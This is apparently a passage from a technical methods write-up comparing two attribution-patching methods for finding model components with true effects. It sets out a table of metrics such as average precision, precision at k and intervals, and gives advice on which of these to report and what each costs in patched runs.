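| AP (random 0.016, layer average 0.10) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 100,000 patched runs |
| Precision at 10; at 30 | 0; 0.33 | 0.9; 0.30 | 5,100 runs if done alone |
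| Kendall among the ten non-zero effects | 1 | 1 | None after the full measurement |
| AP with zero replacement (random 0.036) | 1.00 | 0.31 | Another 100,000 runs |
| 95% interval for AP, matched prompts | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.90 to 1.00 | Computing time only |

Every report should include the zero shares. They take no extra work, and readers need them to work out the attainable range or the likely effect of shared zeros. A researcher who reports no rank correlation over all components can omit the range.

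Someone who only wants a list of components to patch can keep precision at k and drop most of the other metrics. The two top-30 lists share nine components, so checking both means patching 51 components instead of 1,000, but it won't reveal what both methods missed. Method B's top 30 misses one component with a true effect, and patching 100 of the other 970 at random would find it only about 10% of the time. Claims about recall, AP or AUROC require patching all 1,000 components.

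The correlation among non-zero effects is the easiest item to drop here. Ten components are too few to estimate it precisely, and Method B scores a perfect 1 even though it misses one component, because that component is the weakest of the ten and ranking it last is correct. With a hundred or more non-zero effects, the correlation is worth reporting if their order matters to the reader.

Computing intervals requires saving each component's effect on each prompt, not just the averages. The useful interval for comparing methods is the one for the difference in AP, which here runs from 0.70 to 0.81 in favor of Method B. A quick screening doesn't need this interval if every selected component will be measured again.

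The second patching distribution takes the most compute of any item, and whether to include it depends on the claim. A study of how well attribution patching approximates one particular replacement can report absolute errors instead. A study that recommends components for deletion needs the second distribution, because patching with zeros reverses which method looks better. The 20 components counted as Method A's false alarms then have effects, and Method B ranks them near the bottom. If a second full measurement would take too much compute, patching the same 51 components with zeros takes 5,100 runs and would show that all of Method A's top 30 have an effect, compared with nine of Method B's.
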